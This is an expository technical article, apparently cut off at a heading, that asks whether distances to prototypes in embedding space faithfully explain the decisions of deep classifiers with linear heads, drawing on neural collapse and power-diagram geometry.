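# Prototype-based explanations of deep classifiers: does distance in feature space reflect the decision rule?

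## Embeddings, linear heads and the argument for prototype distance

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It can be very accurate, but its decisions are hard to understand because they depend on millions of learned numbers, few of which a person can interpret individually. Prototype-based explanations account for a decision by comparison. For example, a network labelled a bird a gull because the vector it computed for the photograph lies close to a vector that represents gulls. Some networks are designed to make such comparisons. A more ambitious proposal is that ordinary classifiers also make them, because of the form of their last layer, so anyone could infer a decision from the distances without altering the network.

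### A small classifier

In a network that sorts photographs of birds into gulls, sparrows and woodpeckers, all the layers except the last form the *encoder*. The encoder turns each photograph into a fixed-length list of numbers called the *embedding*, written z. In a convolutional network, a common type for images, the encoder first produces a grid of vectors, one for each region of the picture, and then averages them into a single z. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, identify this averaging as the common element of widely used designs such as ResNet and DenseNet. The embedding has 512 entries in the ResNet34 network of their experiments, but two are enough for the bird example.

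The last layer is the *linear head*. For each class k, it has a weight vector w_k, which is the same length as z, and a number b_k, the bias. The score for class k is w_k·z + b_k, where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. These scores are called *logits*. Suppose the encoder turns a photograph into z = (4, 2), and the head has weights (1, 0) and bias 0 for gull, weights (0, 1) and bias 1 for sparrow, and weights (−1, 1) and bias 1 for woodpecker. The logits are then 4 for gull, 3 for sparrow and −1 for woodpecker.

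Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For the photograph, this gives 73% gull, 27% sparrow and 0.5% woodpecker. A class with a larger logit always gets a higher probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them.

Training usually adjusts the encoder and the head together to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class and has no term for prototypes.

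### Prototypes and three ways of comparing

Here, a *prototype* is a vector in embedding space, the space of all possible z, that stands for a class, a part or an attribute. Researchers use the term more loosely. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, use the class mean, which is the average embedding of a class's examples. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation*, also apply the term to the weight vectors of the head. Other authors require a prototype to lie on or very near a real training example, so that they can show it as an image. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, distinguish prototypes of whole objects from part prototypes, which networks such as ProtoPNet compare with image patches. These vectors can lie in quite different places, so a claim about distance to "the prototype"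 is ambiguous unless it specifies the vector.

We also need to specify how to compare an embedding z with a prototype p. Squared Euclidean distance, ‖z − p‖², sums the squared differences between their entries, so a small value means a close match. Cosine similarity is the dot product z·p divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It depends only on the angle between them and reaches 1 when they point the same way. The plain dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle, so doubling p doubles the score. The example below compares z = (4, 2) with a prototype for each of our three classes.

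| Class prototype | Squared Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull (4, 1) | **1** | 0.98 | 18 |
| Sparrow (2, 1) | 5 | **1.00** | 10 |
| Woodpecker (8, 0) | 20 | 0.89 | **32** |

The best match is a gull by distance, a sparrow by cosine and a woodpecker by dot product. The example is contrived, since the prototypes have very unequal lengths. If their lengths were equal, all three measures would rank them the same way. But the choice of measure also matters in practice. In few-shot learning, where a classifier must handle new classes from a handful of examples each, Snell and colleagues found that squared Euclidean distance gave substantially better accuracy than cosine similarity. They conjecture that the difference is related to their use of means as prototypes. The mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the examples it summarizes,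 and cosine distance does not belong to the family of measures that the mean minimizes in this way.

### Where the idea comes from

The word "prototype" had a history in psychology before it came into machine learning. Rosch and Mervis (1975) worked from the view that some natural categories have an internal structure, with a prototype (the clearest cases, or best examples) and less typical members. On an older view, a category has a simple set of defining features, and everything with those features is an equal member. Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, give the pigeon as a typical bird and the penguin as an atypical one. They object that most prototype methods in deep learning use the name without the theory. Ordinary Euclidean distance treats every feature as equally relevant to every category, whereas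 in Rosch's account some attributes matter much more to a category than others. Their distance therefore weights each feature by its relevance to the category, and they compute the prototype from typical members only.

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, used image representations from deep networks to model more than 500,000 human judgments of 10,000 photographs. Flexible cognitive models given rich representations fit the judgments best. This is evidence about how people categorize images, but it doesn't show how the network that supplied the representations classifies them.

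In engineering, prototype methods descend from the nearest-mean classifier, which averages the training examples of each class and gives a new input the label of the closest average. Learning vector quantization, which Teuvo Kohonen invented, adjusts the prototypes during training. In its basic form, it takes each training example in turn, finds the nearest prototype, and moves that prototype closer if the two classes match and further away if they don't. Early versions used hand-designed features, but the method is now also used with deep encoders. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) compares a descendant of the method with a standard linear head. Each prototype in that descendant starts as an image and passes through the encoder like any other input, so it can be viewed as an image throughout training.

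Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built the comparison with prototypes into a deep network and trained all its parts together. Their network for handwritten digits compresses an image to an embedding of 40 numbers. A prototype layer stores 15 vectors of the same length and computes the squared Euclidean distance from the embedding to each. The final layer multiplies these distances by learned weights to produce ten logits, one per digit. A decoder, trained with the other parts to reconstruct images from their embeddings, can turn any prototype into a picture.

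Two extra terms in the training objective keep those pictures meaningful. One pulls every prototype towards at least one training example, and the other pulls every training example towards at least one prototype. When Li and colleagues dropped the first term in a second experiment, on images of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars. With the constraints, the network was nearly as accurate as a regular convolutional network, scoring 99.22% against 99.23% on the digit test set and 93.5% against 94.2% on the cars.

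For one test image of a 6, the three closest prototypes were the three that decode to a 6, and the network gave that class a probability of 99.99%. Li and colleagues call such explanations "loyal to what the network actually computes", which is right in the sense that the network calculates these distances on its way to the answer. But the nearest prototype does not determine the class by itself, because all 15 distances enter every logit. For example, one prototype that decodes to something like a 2 has its most negative weights for the classes 7 and 8, so a large distance from it lowers their logits more than that of class 2. The network reduces to the nearest-prototype rule, which picks the class of the closest prototype, only in a special case that Li and colleagues describe, where each class has one prototype and fixed weights make each logit the negative of a single distance.

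An ordinary classifier has no layer that computes distances, so explaining its decisions by distance requires showing that its linear head is equivalent to such a layer.

### What a faithful explanation is

Explanations should meet the standard of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a system that learns from human-written justifications to write one for each of its decisions may produce text that reads well but need not reflect how it reached the decision. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a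 model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning.

Prototype explanations are especially exposed to this confusion. Two photographs of gulls side by side are persuasive whatever the network computed. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of quality. They would also exclude the correct labels, since an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. They want the claim that a design is "inherently interpretable" to be checked like any other. Such checks are rare. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical imaging, examined 101 core papers. Of these, 26 offer explicit explanations by parts or cases, and four of the 26 test whether the explanations are faithful. The survey adds that comparison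 with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier.

One way to check an explanation's faithfulness is to run it as a classifier and see whether it reproduces the model's decisions. A nearest-prototype rule can be tested this way. Its *agreement* with the network is the share of inputs on which both give the same class, whether or not that class is correct. Disagreement is direct evidence against faithfulness. High agreement is weaker evidence for it, because one must assume that models that make the same predictions also reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption in much of the literature but leave open whether it is sound. They also doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, and propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

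It also matters which part of the computation the explanation is meant to describe. The encoder turns the photograph into z, and the head turns z into logits. Even an exact explanation of the head can leave out why this photograph produced this z. In ResNet34, the head is one of 34 layers with weights. Snell and colleagues, whose classifier is linear in the embedding, suggest that such a simple final rule works well because the encoder can learn all the non-linearity the task requires. If so, the encoder handles most of the difficulty of the task before z is compared with any prototype.

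### The argument in five premises

The case for reading distance as an explanation of ordinary classifiers runs as follows.

1. A linear head chooses the class: the network outputs the class with the largest w_k·z + b_k.
2. A linear head is equivalent to a rule that matches the embedding against one prototype per class.
3. So distance to the class prototypes is what decides.
4. The same holds for attribute prototypes, vectors that stand for a property such as "striped wing".
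5. So distance to prototypes measures the model's reasoning.

The steps come from different works, written for different purposes. Premise 1 describes the standard architecture. It also covers networks that end in a small stack of layers if the last layer is linear, since the others can be counted as part of the encoder.

Premise 2 has several versions. Snell and colleagues rewrite squared distances to class means as a linear head. Boubekki and Clemmensen start with a linear head and, in their theorem, treat its weight vectors as the prototypes and the dot product as the measure of similarity. Zhou and colleagues treat the weight vectors the same way in networks that label every pixel of an image. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) also treats the weight vectors as prototypes but compares them with the embedding by cosine similarity, so the biases and the lengths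 of the weight vectors do not affect the decision.

Premise 3 narrows "matching" to distance. Zhou and colleagues interpret decisions this way in a classifier designed for it, which gives each pixel the class of its closest prototype, with the centres of clusters of training pixels as prototypes. The premise extends this interpretation to heads trained in the ordinary way. In a related substitution, *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) replaces learned weights with the directions of the class means and reports that the resulting classifier closely tracks trained linear ones.

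Premise 4 shifts the argument from what the input is to what it resembles. *Attribute Prototype Network for Any-Shot Learning* (2022) learns prototypes for attributes of birds, such as "black eye" and "blue crown", and finds the image region that most resembles each one. *FunnyNodules* (2025), a customizable medical dataset for evaluating explanations, gives a similar example, in which the explanation is that a lung nodule is malignant because its spiculation (the spikes along its edge) strongly resembles that of a learned prototype.

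Premise 5 treats the comparison as a measurement. *FunnyNodules* scores the correctness of "prototype-based reasoning" by whether the prototype selected for each attribute has the right attribute value and by how accurately the diagnosis follows from the selected prototypes alone. For the bird classifier, premise 5 means that a small distance between a photograph's embedding and the prototype for "striped wing" shows that the stripes contributed to the decision, and that a smaller distance shows that they contributed more.

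## How a linear head and a nearest-prototype rule convert into each other

According to premise 2, a linear head classifies inputs the same way as a comparison with one prototype per class. If the comparison uses squared Euclidean distance, one line of algebra converts a set of prototypes into a linear head. Converting a head into prototypes is possible only under a condition. When that condition holds, infinitely many sets of prototypes work, and their distances from the same embedding differ.

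### From prototypes to a linear head

Let p_k be the prototype of class k. Snell and colleagues multiply out its squared distance from an embedding z:

‖z − p_k‖² = ‖z‖² − 2p_k·z + ‖p_k‖²

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it does not affect which distance is smallest. Dropping it and reversing the signs of the other two terms leaves 2p_k·z − ‖p_k‖², which is largest for the nearest prototype. This is the logit of a linear head with weight vector w_k = 2p_k and bias b_k = −‖p_k‖².

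For example, the gull, sparrow and woodpecker prototypes (4, 1), (2, 1) and (8, 0) become the weight vectors (8, 2), (4, 2) and (16, 0), with biases −17, −5 and −64. The photograph with embedding z = (4, 2) then has logits 19, 15 and 0, and its squared distances to the prototypes are 1, 5 and 20. Each squared distance equals ‖z‖² minus the corresponding logit, with ‖z‖² = 20, so gull leads sparrow by 4 in both logits and squared distances.

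Dropping ‖z‖² also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Snell and colleagues apply softmax to the negative squared distances, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a term shared by every class cancels. *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Sharma, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version with half the squared distance, which makes the weight vector p_k and the bias −½‖p_k‖². Halving the squared distances preserves the ranking of the classes and brings their probabilities closer together.

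Replacing squared Euclidean distance with plain distance leaves the nearest prototype unchanged but changes the probabilities. Differences between plain distances are not linear in z, so no linear head can reproduce the probabilities that softmax gives over them. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless train their own classifier with plain distance. Squared distance makes training sensitive to outliers, because a training example moves a prototype more the further away it is.

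A head made from prototypes is more constrained than an ordinary linear head, because each prototype fixes both a weight vector and a bias. Sharma and colleagues consider this an advantage when some classes have far more training examples than others. An ordinary head tends to develop longer weight vectors for the common classes, which favours them. Lengthening a prototype doesn't favour its class in the same way, because the bias −‖p_k‖² falls as the dot product rises. In their experiments, the prototypes ended up very similar in length.

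### Prototypes of equal length

Distance, cosine similarity and the dot product pick the same prototype when the prototypes have equal length, because ‖p_k‖² is then the same for every class and drops out of the comparison. This holds for an embedding of any length. Beggas (2026) states in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* that a linear head without biases always picks the class with the nearest prototype if its weight vectors are equally long prototypes multiplied by one positive number.

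In *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights*, Qi, Brown and Lowe (2017) build this equivalence into a network. They rescale every embedding and every weight vector to length 1 and leave out the biases. For two vectors u and v of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v, so the weight vector with the highest cosine to an embedding is also the nearest to it. An embedding can therefore be used as a weight vector. To add a new bird species, they embed one photograph of it and use the result as the weight vector of the new class. With several photographs, they average the embeddings and rescale the average to length 1.

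Cosines cover too narrow a range for softmax. With 100 classes, a cosine of 1 for the correct class and −1 for all the others would give the correct class a probability of only 6.9%. The network therefore multiplies all cosines by a learned factor. Because every class shares this factor, the network still predicts the class with the nearest weight vector. A separate factor for each class would break the equivalence with distance. Qi and colleagues also tried separate factors, saw no significant effect on accuracy, and used the single factor.

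### Power diagrams

Ordinary training does not require weight vectors of equal length, or biases that match them. Suppose we nevertheless reverse the formula w_k = 2p_k and take w_k/2 as the prototype of class k. Expanding the square as before gives

w_k·z + b_k = ‖z‖² − (‖z − w_k/2‖² − r_k), where r_k = b_k + ‖w_k‖²/4.

The head therefore picks the class for which the squared distance minus a class-specific offset r_k is smallest. *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2022) derives this form and uses it to compare classifiers geometrically. A nearest-prototype rule divides the embedding space into a Voronoi diagram, in which each region contains the points closest to one centre. A linear head divides it into a *power diagram*, in which each centre also has an offset, and a larger offset expands its class's region. The boundary between two classes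 is still flat and perpendicular to the line through their centres, but it need not lie halfway between them. It can lie beyond one of the centres, which puts that centre in the other class's region.

If the offset r_k is positive, we can picture it as the squared radius of a sphere around the centre. A negative offset has no such picture, but we can always make all the offsets non-negative, because adding the same number to each leaves the diagram unchanged (*The Geometry of Deep Networks*, 2019). If the offsets are equal, the power diagram is an ordinary Voronoi diagram.

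Ignoring unequal offsets can change the predicted class, so distances to the halved weight vectors may not explain the network's decision. Take two classes with weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 4), no biases, and the embedding z = (1, 0.6). The logits are 2 and 2.4, so the head predicts class 2. The halved weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 2), at squared distances of 0.36 and 2.96 from z, so the nearest-prototype rule gives class 1. The offsets are 1 and 4. Subtracting them from the squared distances gives −0.64 and −1.04, so the rule now gives class 2, by the same margin of 0.4 as the logits.

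An offset can reflect how common a class is. Snell and colleagues relate their rule to a statistical model in which each class forms a cloud of points around its prototype. If some classes are more common than others, the model multiplies the term for class k by the class's frequency π_k, which adds the logarithm of π_k to the score. A class nine times as common as another therefore has an offset 2.2 higher. Sharma and colleagues use a similar term, a multiple of the logarithm of the class size, during training and drop it afterwards.

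We can read an offset as a frequency only if something other than the head fixes the prototypes, for example if they are class means. Otherwise the offsets depend on an arbitrary vector v. Adding v to every halved weight vector gives prototypes p_k = w_k/2 + v and offsets b_k + ‖p_k‖², so changing v shifts each class's offset by a different amount. A suitable v may therefore make all the offsets equal.

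### Removing the offsets

Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020) use such a shift in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* to turn a head without biases into a nearest-prototype rule. They prove that for c classes and an embedding with at least c − 1 dimensions, there are c prototypes, all equally far from the origin, such that the head always chooses the class with the nearest prototype.

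The proof starts by adding the same vector v to every weight vector. This adds the same number, v·z, to every logit, so neither the decision nor the probabilities change. If v makes all the vectors w_k + v equally long, they can serve as prototypes, because the one with the largest dot product with z is then also the nearest to z.

All that remains is to find v. Setting ‖w_1 + v‖² equal to ‖w_k + v‖² and cancelling ‖v‖² from both sides gives

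2(w_1 − w_k)·v = ‖w_k‖² − ‖w_1‖², for k = 2, …, c.

(Hess and colleagues print the right-hand side with the opposite sign, an error that doesn't affect the argument.) These are c − 1 linear equations for the d unknown entries of v. Hess and colleagues conclude from d ≥ c − 1 that a solution exists, but this doesn't follow, because equations can contradict each other however many unknowns they have. The theorem must also assume that the equations have a solution. They always do if the differences w_1 − w_k are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, which is a stronger condition than d ≥ c − 1.

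Adding the same vector v to every weight vector cannot always make their lengths equal. For example, let e be a vector of length 1 in a space of two or more dimensions, and let the weight vectors be 0, e and 2e. Then e + v has the same length as v only if e·v = −1/2, and 2e + v has the same length as v only if e·v = −1, so no v works for all three. Geometrically, if all the vectors w_k + v had the same length, the weight vectors would lie on a sphere centered at −v. This is impossible here because the three weight vectors lie on one line, and a line meets a sphere in at most two points.

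No other choice of prototypes would reproduce this head's decisions either. The logits are 0, t and 2t, where t = e·z. The second class never wins, because the third beats it when t is positive and the first beats it when t is negative. But under a nearest-prototype rule with distinct prototypes, every class wins somewhere, because an embedding that coincides with one prototype is at distance zero from it and farther from the others.

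Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call a class *unargmaxable* if no input can give it the highest score. In a head without biases, this happens when the class's weight vector lies inside the region enclosed by the other weight vectors. The risk is greatest for language and translation models, whose classes are words and word fragments. A translation model may have about 30,000 classes but an embedding with only 1,024 entries. Grivas and colleagues searched 7 language models and 143 translation models and found unargmaxable classes in 13, all translation models. Most of the affected classes were rare, noisy vocabulary entries, so this obstacle seldom matters in practice.

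A head can also lack matching prototypes when every class is predicted somewhere. Suppose four classes in two dimensions have weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −2), and no biases. The first three vectors lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin and the fourth lies outside it, so no v works. No other set of prototypes works either. The four regions meet at the origin, so the prototypes would have to be equally far from it, and each boundary would have to halve the angle between two neighbouring prototypes. The angles of two opposite regions would then add up to 180 degrees, but those of the second and fourth classes add up to about 217 degrees.

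The theorem therefore covers some familiar networks but not others. A network that classifies 200 bird species from a 512-entry embedding gives 199 equations in 512 unknowns, so exact prototypes exist unless the weight vectors are dependent. ViT-B/16, a widely used image classifier, has a 768-entry embedding for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, as Shin and Kim (2026) note in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. It gives 999 equations in 768 unknowns, which generally have no solution. Beggas reaches the same condition by asking when a head without biases can raise each class in turn above all the others while keeping the others tied. It can do this exactly when the differences between its weight vectors are linearly independent.

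Most heads have biases. Hess and colleagues handle them by appending a 1 to every embedding and the bias to every weight vector, so the prototypes have one more dimension than the original embeddings. We can keep the prototypes in the original space by choosing v so that ‖w_k/2 + v‖² + b_k is the same for every class. This again gives c − 1 linear equations, which have a solution if the weight differences are linearly independent.

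We can apply this to the bird classifier that opened the discussion of linear heads, with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) and biases 0, 1 and 1. The solution is v = (0.25, −0.75), which gives these prototypes:

| Class | Prototype | Squared distance from (4, 2) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | (0.75, −0.75) | 18.125 | 4 |
| Sparrow | (0.25, −0.25) | 19.125 | 3 |
| Woodpecker | (−0.25, −0.25) | 23.125 | −1 |

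The gull prototype is nearer than the sparrow prototype by 1 and nearer than the woodpecker prototype by 5, and these differences equal the gaps between the logits. But these prototypes are hard to interpret as typical birds. Many encoders end with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so their embeddings have no negative entries. Hess and colleagues point out that embeddings may then never come close to the prototypes of their theorem. All three prototypes here have a negative entry, so such an encoder could not map any photograph to one of them, and there would be no picture to show as the "prototypical gull".

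The theorem also helps explain an experiment by Ma and colleagues, who trained linear heads on a handful of examples of five classes, once in the ordinary way and once with each bias tied to its weight vector by b_k = −‖w_k‖²/4, which makes every offset zero. With one example per class, tying the biases changed accuracy from 65.45% to 65.58% on miniImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, and from 79.66% to 79.63% on a set of bird photographs. Both changes are well within the margins of error of about 0.44 points. The tied heads have fewer parameters, and Ma and colleagues remark that they still did better on two of the three datasets. But with five classes and an embedding of many dimensions, tied heads can produce essentially every set of probabilities that ordinary heads can, so we should expect little difference. We can't draw conclusions from this experiment about networks with more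 classes than dimensions, where tying the biases does restrict the head.

### Many sets of prototypes for one head

The halved weight vectors were only a convenient place to start. More generally, let p_k = s·w_k + v, where s is any positive number and v any vector. These prototypes reproduce the head's decisions whenever ‖s·w_k + v‖² + 2s·b_k has the same value for every class. To see why, call that value C and write ℓ_k for the logit w_k·z + b_k. Multiplying out the square gives

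‖z − p_k‖² = ‖z‖² − 2v·z + C − 2s·ℓ_k.

Only the last term depends on the class, and it gets smaller as the logit gets larger, so the nearest prototype belongs to the class with the largest logit. Subtracting the equation for class k from the one for class j gives the distance difference:

‖z − p_j‖² − ‖z − p_k‖² = 2s(ℓ_k − ℓ_j).

Differences between squared distances are therefore logit gaps multiplied by a constant. With s = 1/2, they equal the gaps, and softmax over the negative squared distances gives the head's own probabilities. With any other s, we have to divide the squared distances by 2s first. Each squared distance also contains ‖z‖² − 2v·z + C, which does not affect the decision but depends on our choice of v.

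A head with weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) and no biases gives the embedding z = (3, 1) logits of 6 and 2. The halved weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are equally long, so they are valid prototypes without further adjustment. The table shows what happens if we shift both prototypes by (−5, −5), or leave them in place and move the embedding to (13, 11).

| Embedding | Prototypes | Squared distances | Distance difference | Logits | Probability of class 1 |
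|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 5 and 9 | 4 | 6 and 2 | 98.2% |
| (3, 1) | (−4, −5) and (−5, −4) | 85 and 89 | 4 | 6 and 2 | 98.2% |
| (13, 11) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 265 and 269 | 4 | 26 and 22 | 98.2% |

The decision and its probability never change, but a reader who saw distances of 5 and 9 would probably think the embedding clearly belonged with the first prototype, while one who saw 265 and 269 would probably think it was far from both and nearly tied between them. Ratios of distances are just as unreliable. The head determines even the differences between distances only up to a common factor, which depends on the scale s. With s = 1, the prototypes are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the squared distances from (3, 1) are 2 and 10, so the difference is 8 rather than 4.

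There can be even more freedom in choosing prototypes if they need to reproduce only the winning class and not the probabilities. Suppose the weight vectors are again 0, e and 2e, but the middle class now has a bias of 1. Its logit, t + 1, is the largest when t lies between −1 and 1. The prototypes −2e, 0 and 2e have exactly these boundaries, so linear independence is sufficient for prototypes to exist but not necessary. The prototypes −1.5e, −0.5e and 2.5e also have these boundaries, because the midpoints between neighbours are the same. But this second set doesn't preserve the relative sizes of the logit gaps, so no rescaling of its squared distances would recover the head's probabilities.

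### Directions the head ignores

In the table, the prototypes and the embedding moved along the same diagonal line. A step along (1, 1) has the same dot product, 2, with both weight vectors, so it raises both logits equally and softmax cancels the change. Beggas calls the set of all such directions the head's invisible subspace. Two embeddings that differ only within it receive identical probabilities, however far apart they are. The differences between 200 class weight vectors span at most 199 dimensions, so in a 512-dimensional feature space the invisible subspace has at least 313. Shifting every prototype by the same vector in this subspace leaves the set valid.

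Components of an embedding that have no effect on any logit may still contain information about the input. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, study services that release embeddings and want to make certain classes unrecognizable in them. Their method first removes these components by projecting every embedding onto the span of the weight vectors, which leaves all the logits unchanged. Otherwise, someone who trained a new classifier on the embeddings could use these components to recover the forgotten classes. Euclidean distance counts them in full, which may make it useful for spotting unusual inputs but doesn't help explain how the head classified an input.

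A head with many classes may have no such directions. Shin and Kim observe that the 1,000 weight vectors in ViT-B/16 can span all 768 dimensions, in which case the logits preserve everything in the embedding. But exact prototypes generally don't exist for such a head. When the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are classes, exact prototypes generally exist but aren't unique. When it has one dimension fewer than there are classes, there is generally one exact set for a given s. For example, the three-bird classifier has a two-dimensional embedding, and requiring its prototypes to reproduce the probabilities with s = 1/2 leaves only the set in the table above.

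Even then, the distances depend on the coordinates the encoder happens to use. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two networks that give identical logits for every input. If neither has redundant dimensions, one network's embeddings are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, plus a shift if the heads have biases. This transformation may stretch some directions and shrink others. For example, we could multiply the first entry of every embedding by 10 and divide the first entry of every weight vector by 10. The embedding (3, 1) becomes (30, 1), and the weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) become (0.2, 0) and (0, 2). The logits are still 6 and 2. One valid pair of prototypes is now (5.05, 0) and (4.95, 1), at squared distances of 623.5 and 627.5. These still differ by 4, but two photographs that were equally far from a prototype in the first network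 need not be equally far from it in the second.

A small distance to a prototype does not mean a confident decision either. When a head has no biases, multiplying an embedding by a positive number never changes its class, so each class occupies a cone with its tip at the origin. Hess and colleagues show that softmax gives high probabilities to long embeddings that point in the direction of their prototype. With the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), an embedding equal to the first has logits of 2 and 0, which give the first class a probability of 88%. The embedding (3, 1), at a squared distance of 5 from the first prototype, gets 98.2%. Multiplying it by 10 increases the squared distance to 941 and the probability to almost 100%.

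Premise 2 is therefore true of many heads, but it supports less of premise 3 than it appears to. If exact prototypes exist, the differences between squared distances determine the class and contain the same information as the gaps between logits. The distance to a single prototype does neither, and the head provides no reason to prefer one valid set of prototypes over another. A researcher who uses class means chooses them for other reasons, and must then check whether the head's weight vectors and biases fit them.

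## Whether head weights and class means coincide in trained networks

People who explain a classifier with prototypes usually want each prototype to resemble the data, so the class mean is the natural choice. For example, the average embedding of the gulls in a training set normally lies among the gulls' embeddings, and we can illustrate it with the nearest photographs. A head may have many valid sets of prototypes or none, so the question is whether training makes the class means a valid set.

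Let m_k be the mean of class k. Differences between squared distances to the class means are proportional to the head's logit gaps, for every possible embedding, exactly when some positive number s and some vector v satisfy

m_k = s·w_k + v, with ‖m_k‖² + 2s·b_k equal for all classes.

The first condition requires the differences between weight vectors to be proportional to the differences between class means. The second fixes the biases, up to a constant that all classes share.

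For example, suppose two classes have the means (4, 1) and (2, 1), the weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the biases −3 and 3. Both conditions hold with s = 1 and v = (3, 1), so the head always picks the class with the nearer mean. Yet the second weight vector points away from its own class mean, with a cosine of −0.89. If we set both biases to zero, the weight vectors still satisfy the first condition, but the head now assigns both class means to the first class. The angle between a weight vector and a class mean is therefore not a reliable test of whether the two rules agree.

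### Neural collapse

The main reason to expect these conditions to hold comes from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three types of convolutional network on seven image datasets, with equally many examples in each class, and kept going long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. The cross-entropy loss can still fall at that stage, because the probability of the correct class can still move closer to 1. In this last phase of training, they observed four tendencies that together make up *neural collapse*:

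1. The embeddings of each class's training examples gather at the class mean.
2. The class means spread out symmetrically around the global mean g, which is the average of all the class means. They become equally far from g, and the angles between the centred means m_k − g become equal and as wide as possible. With c classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(c − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes.
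3. The weight vectors line up with the centred means, up to a scaling factor that all classes share.
4. The head's decisions approach those of the nearest-class-mean rule.

Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two properties imply the other two for a head trained to its optimum on fixed embeddings. The last step of the proof shows that if the weight vectors equal the centred means times a positive number α, and the biases minimise a least-squares loss, then the logit of class k is α(m_k − g)·(z − g) plus a constant. The centred means all have the same length, so the class with the largest logit is also the class whose mean is nearest to z. This holds for every z, including embeddings far from all the means.

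Papyan and colleagues tested the fourth property on images outside the training set. They compared the class the head predicted with the class whose training mean was nearest. The share of images for which the two differed fell towards zero during training.

Agreement on the training images would be much weaker evidence. Once the head labels them all correctly and each embedding lies nearest to its own class mean, both rules return the correct label. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022) note in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* that comparing the nearest class mean with the network's decision on training images is then much like comparing it with the correct labels. They measure the mismatch between the network's final decision and the nearest class mean in each layer's output, on both training and test data. The mismatch was generally lower in deeper layers, both in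 image classifiers and in BERT, a language model that they trained further on two-class text tasks. The nearest-class-mean rule thus approximates the network best in the final embedding, which the linear head takes as input.

### Collapse on new inputs

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) asked whether new images also have embeddings close to their class means. They divided the average squared distance between embeddings and their class means by the average squared distance between the class means and the global mean. This ratio usually approached zero on training images, but on test images it stayed well above zero for every combination of dataset and network they tried. More training data reduced the spread of the test embeddings but increased that of the training embeddings when training stopped. They conclude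 that neural collapse mainly describes how networks fit their training data.

Full collapse on new inputs is implausible because every new image would have to land exactly on the mean of its most probable class, even if the network had trained on only ten images. The embeddings would then give the best possible classification of images that the network had no way of learning about.

Full collapse would also be undesirable for anyone who wanted to reuse the embeddings. Hui and colleagues imagine a network that sorts ten kinds of images into two broad classes of five kinds each. After full collapse, all the embeddings would lie at two points, so no classifier using them could identify more than 20% of the images by kind. In their experiments, networks that had collapsed more on two broad classes also did worse after further training on the finer ones.

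Hui and colleagues measured the spread of the embeddings but did not compare the head's decisions with the nearest class mean. Spread alone doesn't make the two rules disagree, because they agree on every embedding if the weight vectors and biases fit the class means exactly. If the fit is slightly off, each rule puts the boundary between two classes in a slightly different place, and the rules disagree about the embeddings that fall between the two boundaries. Test embeddings can scatter into that gap even when the training embeddings have collapsed and lie outside it. The results of Hui and colleagues are therefore compatible with the high agreement on test images that Papyan and colleagues observed, but collapse on the training set doesn't imply that agreement.

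### Training for collapse

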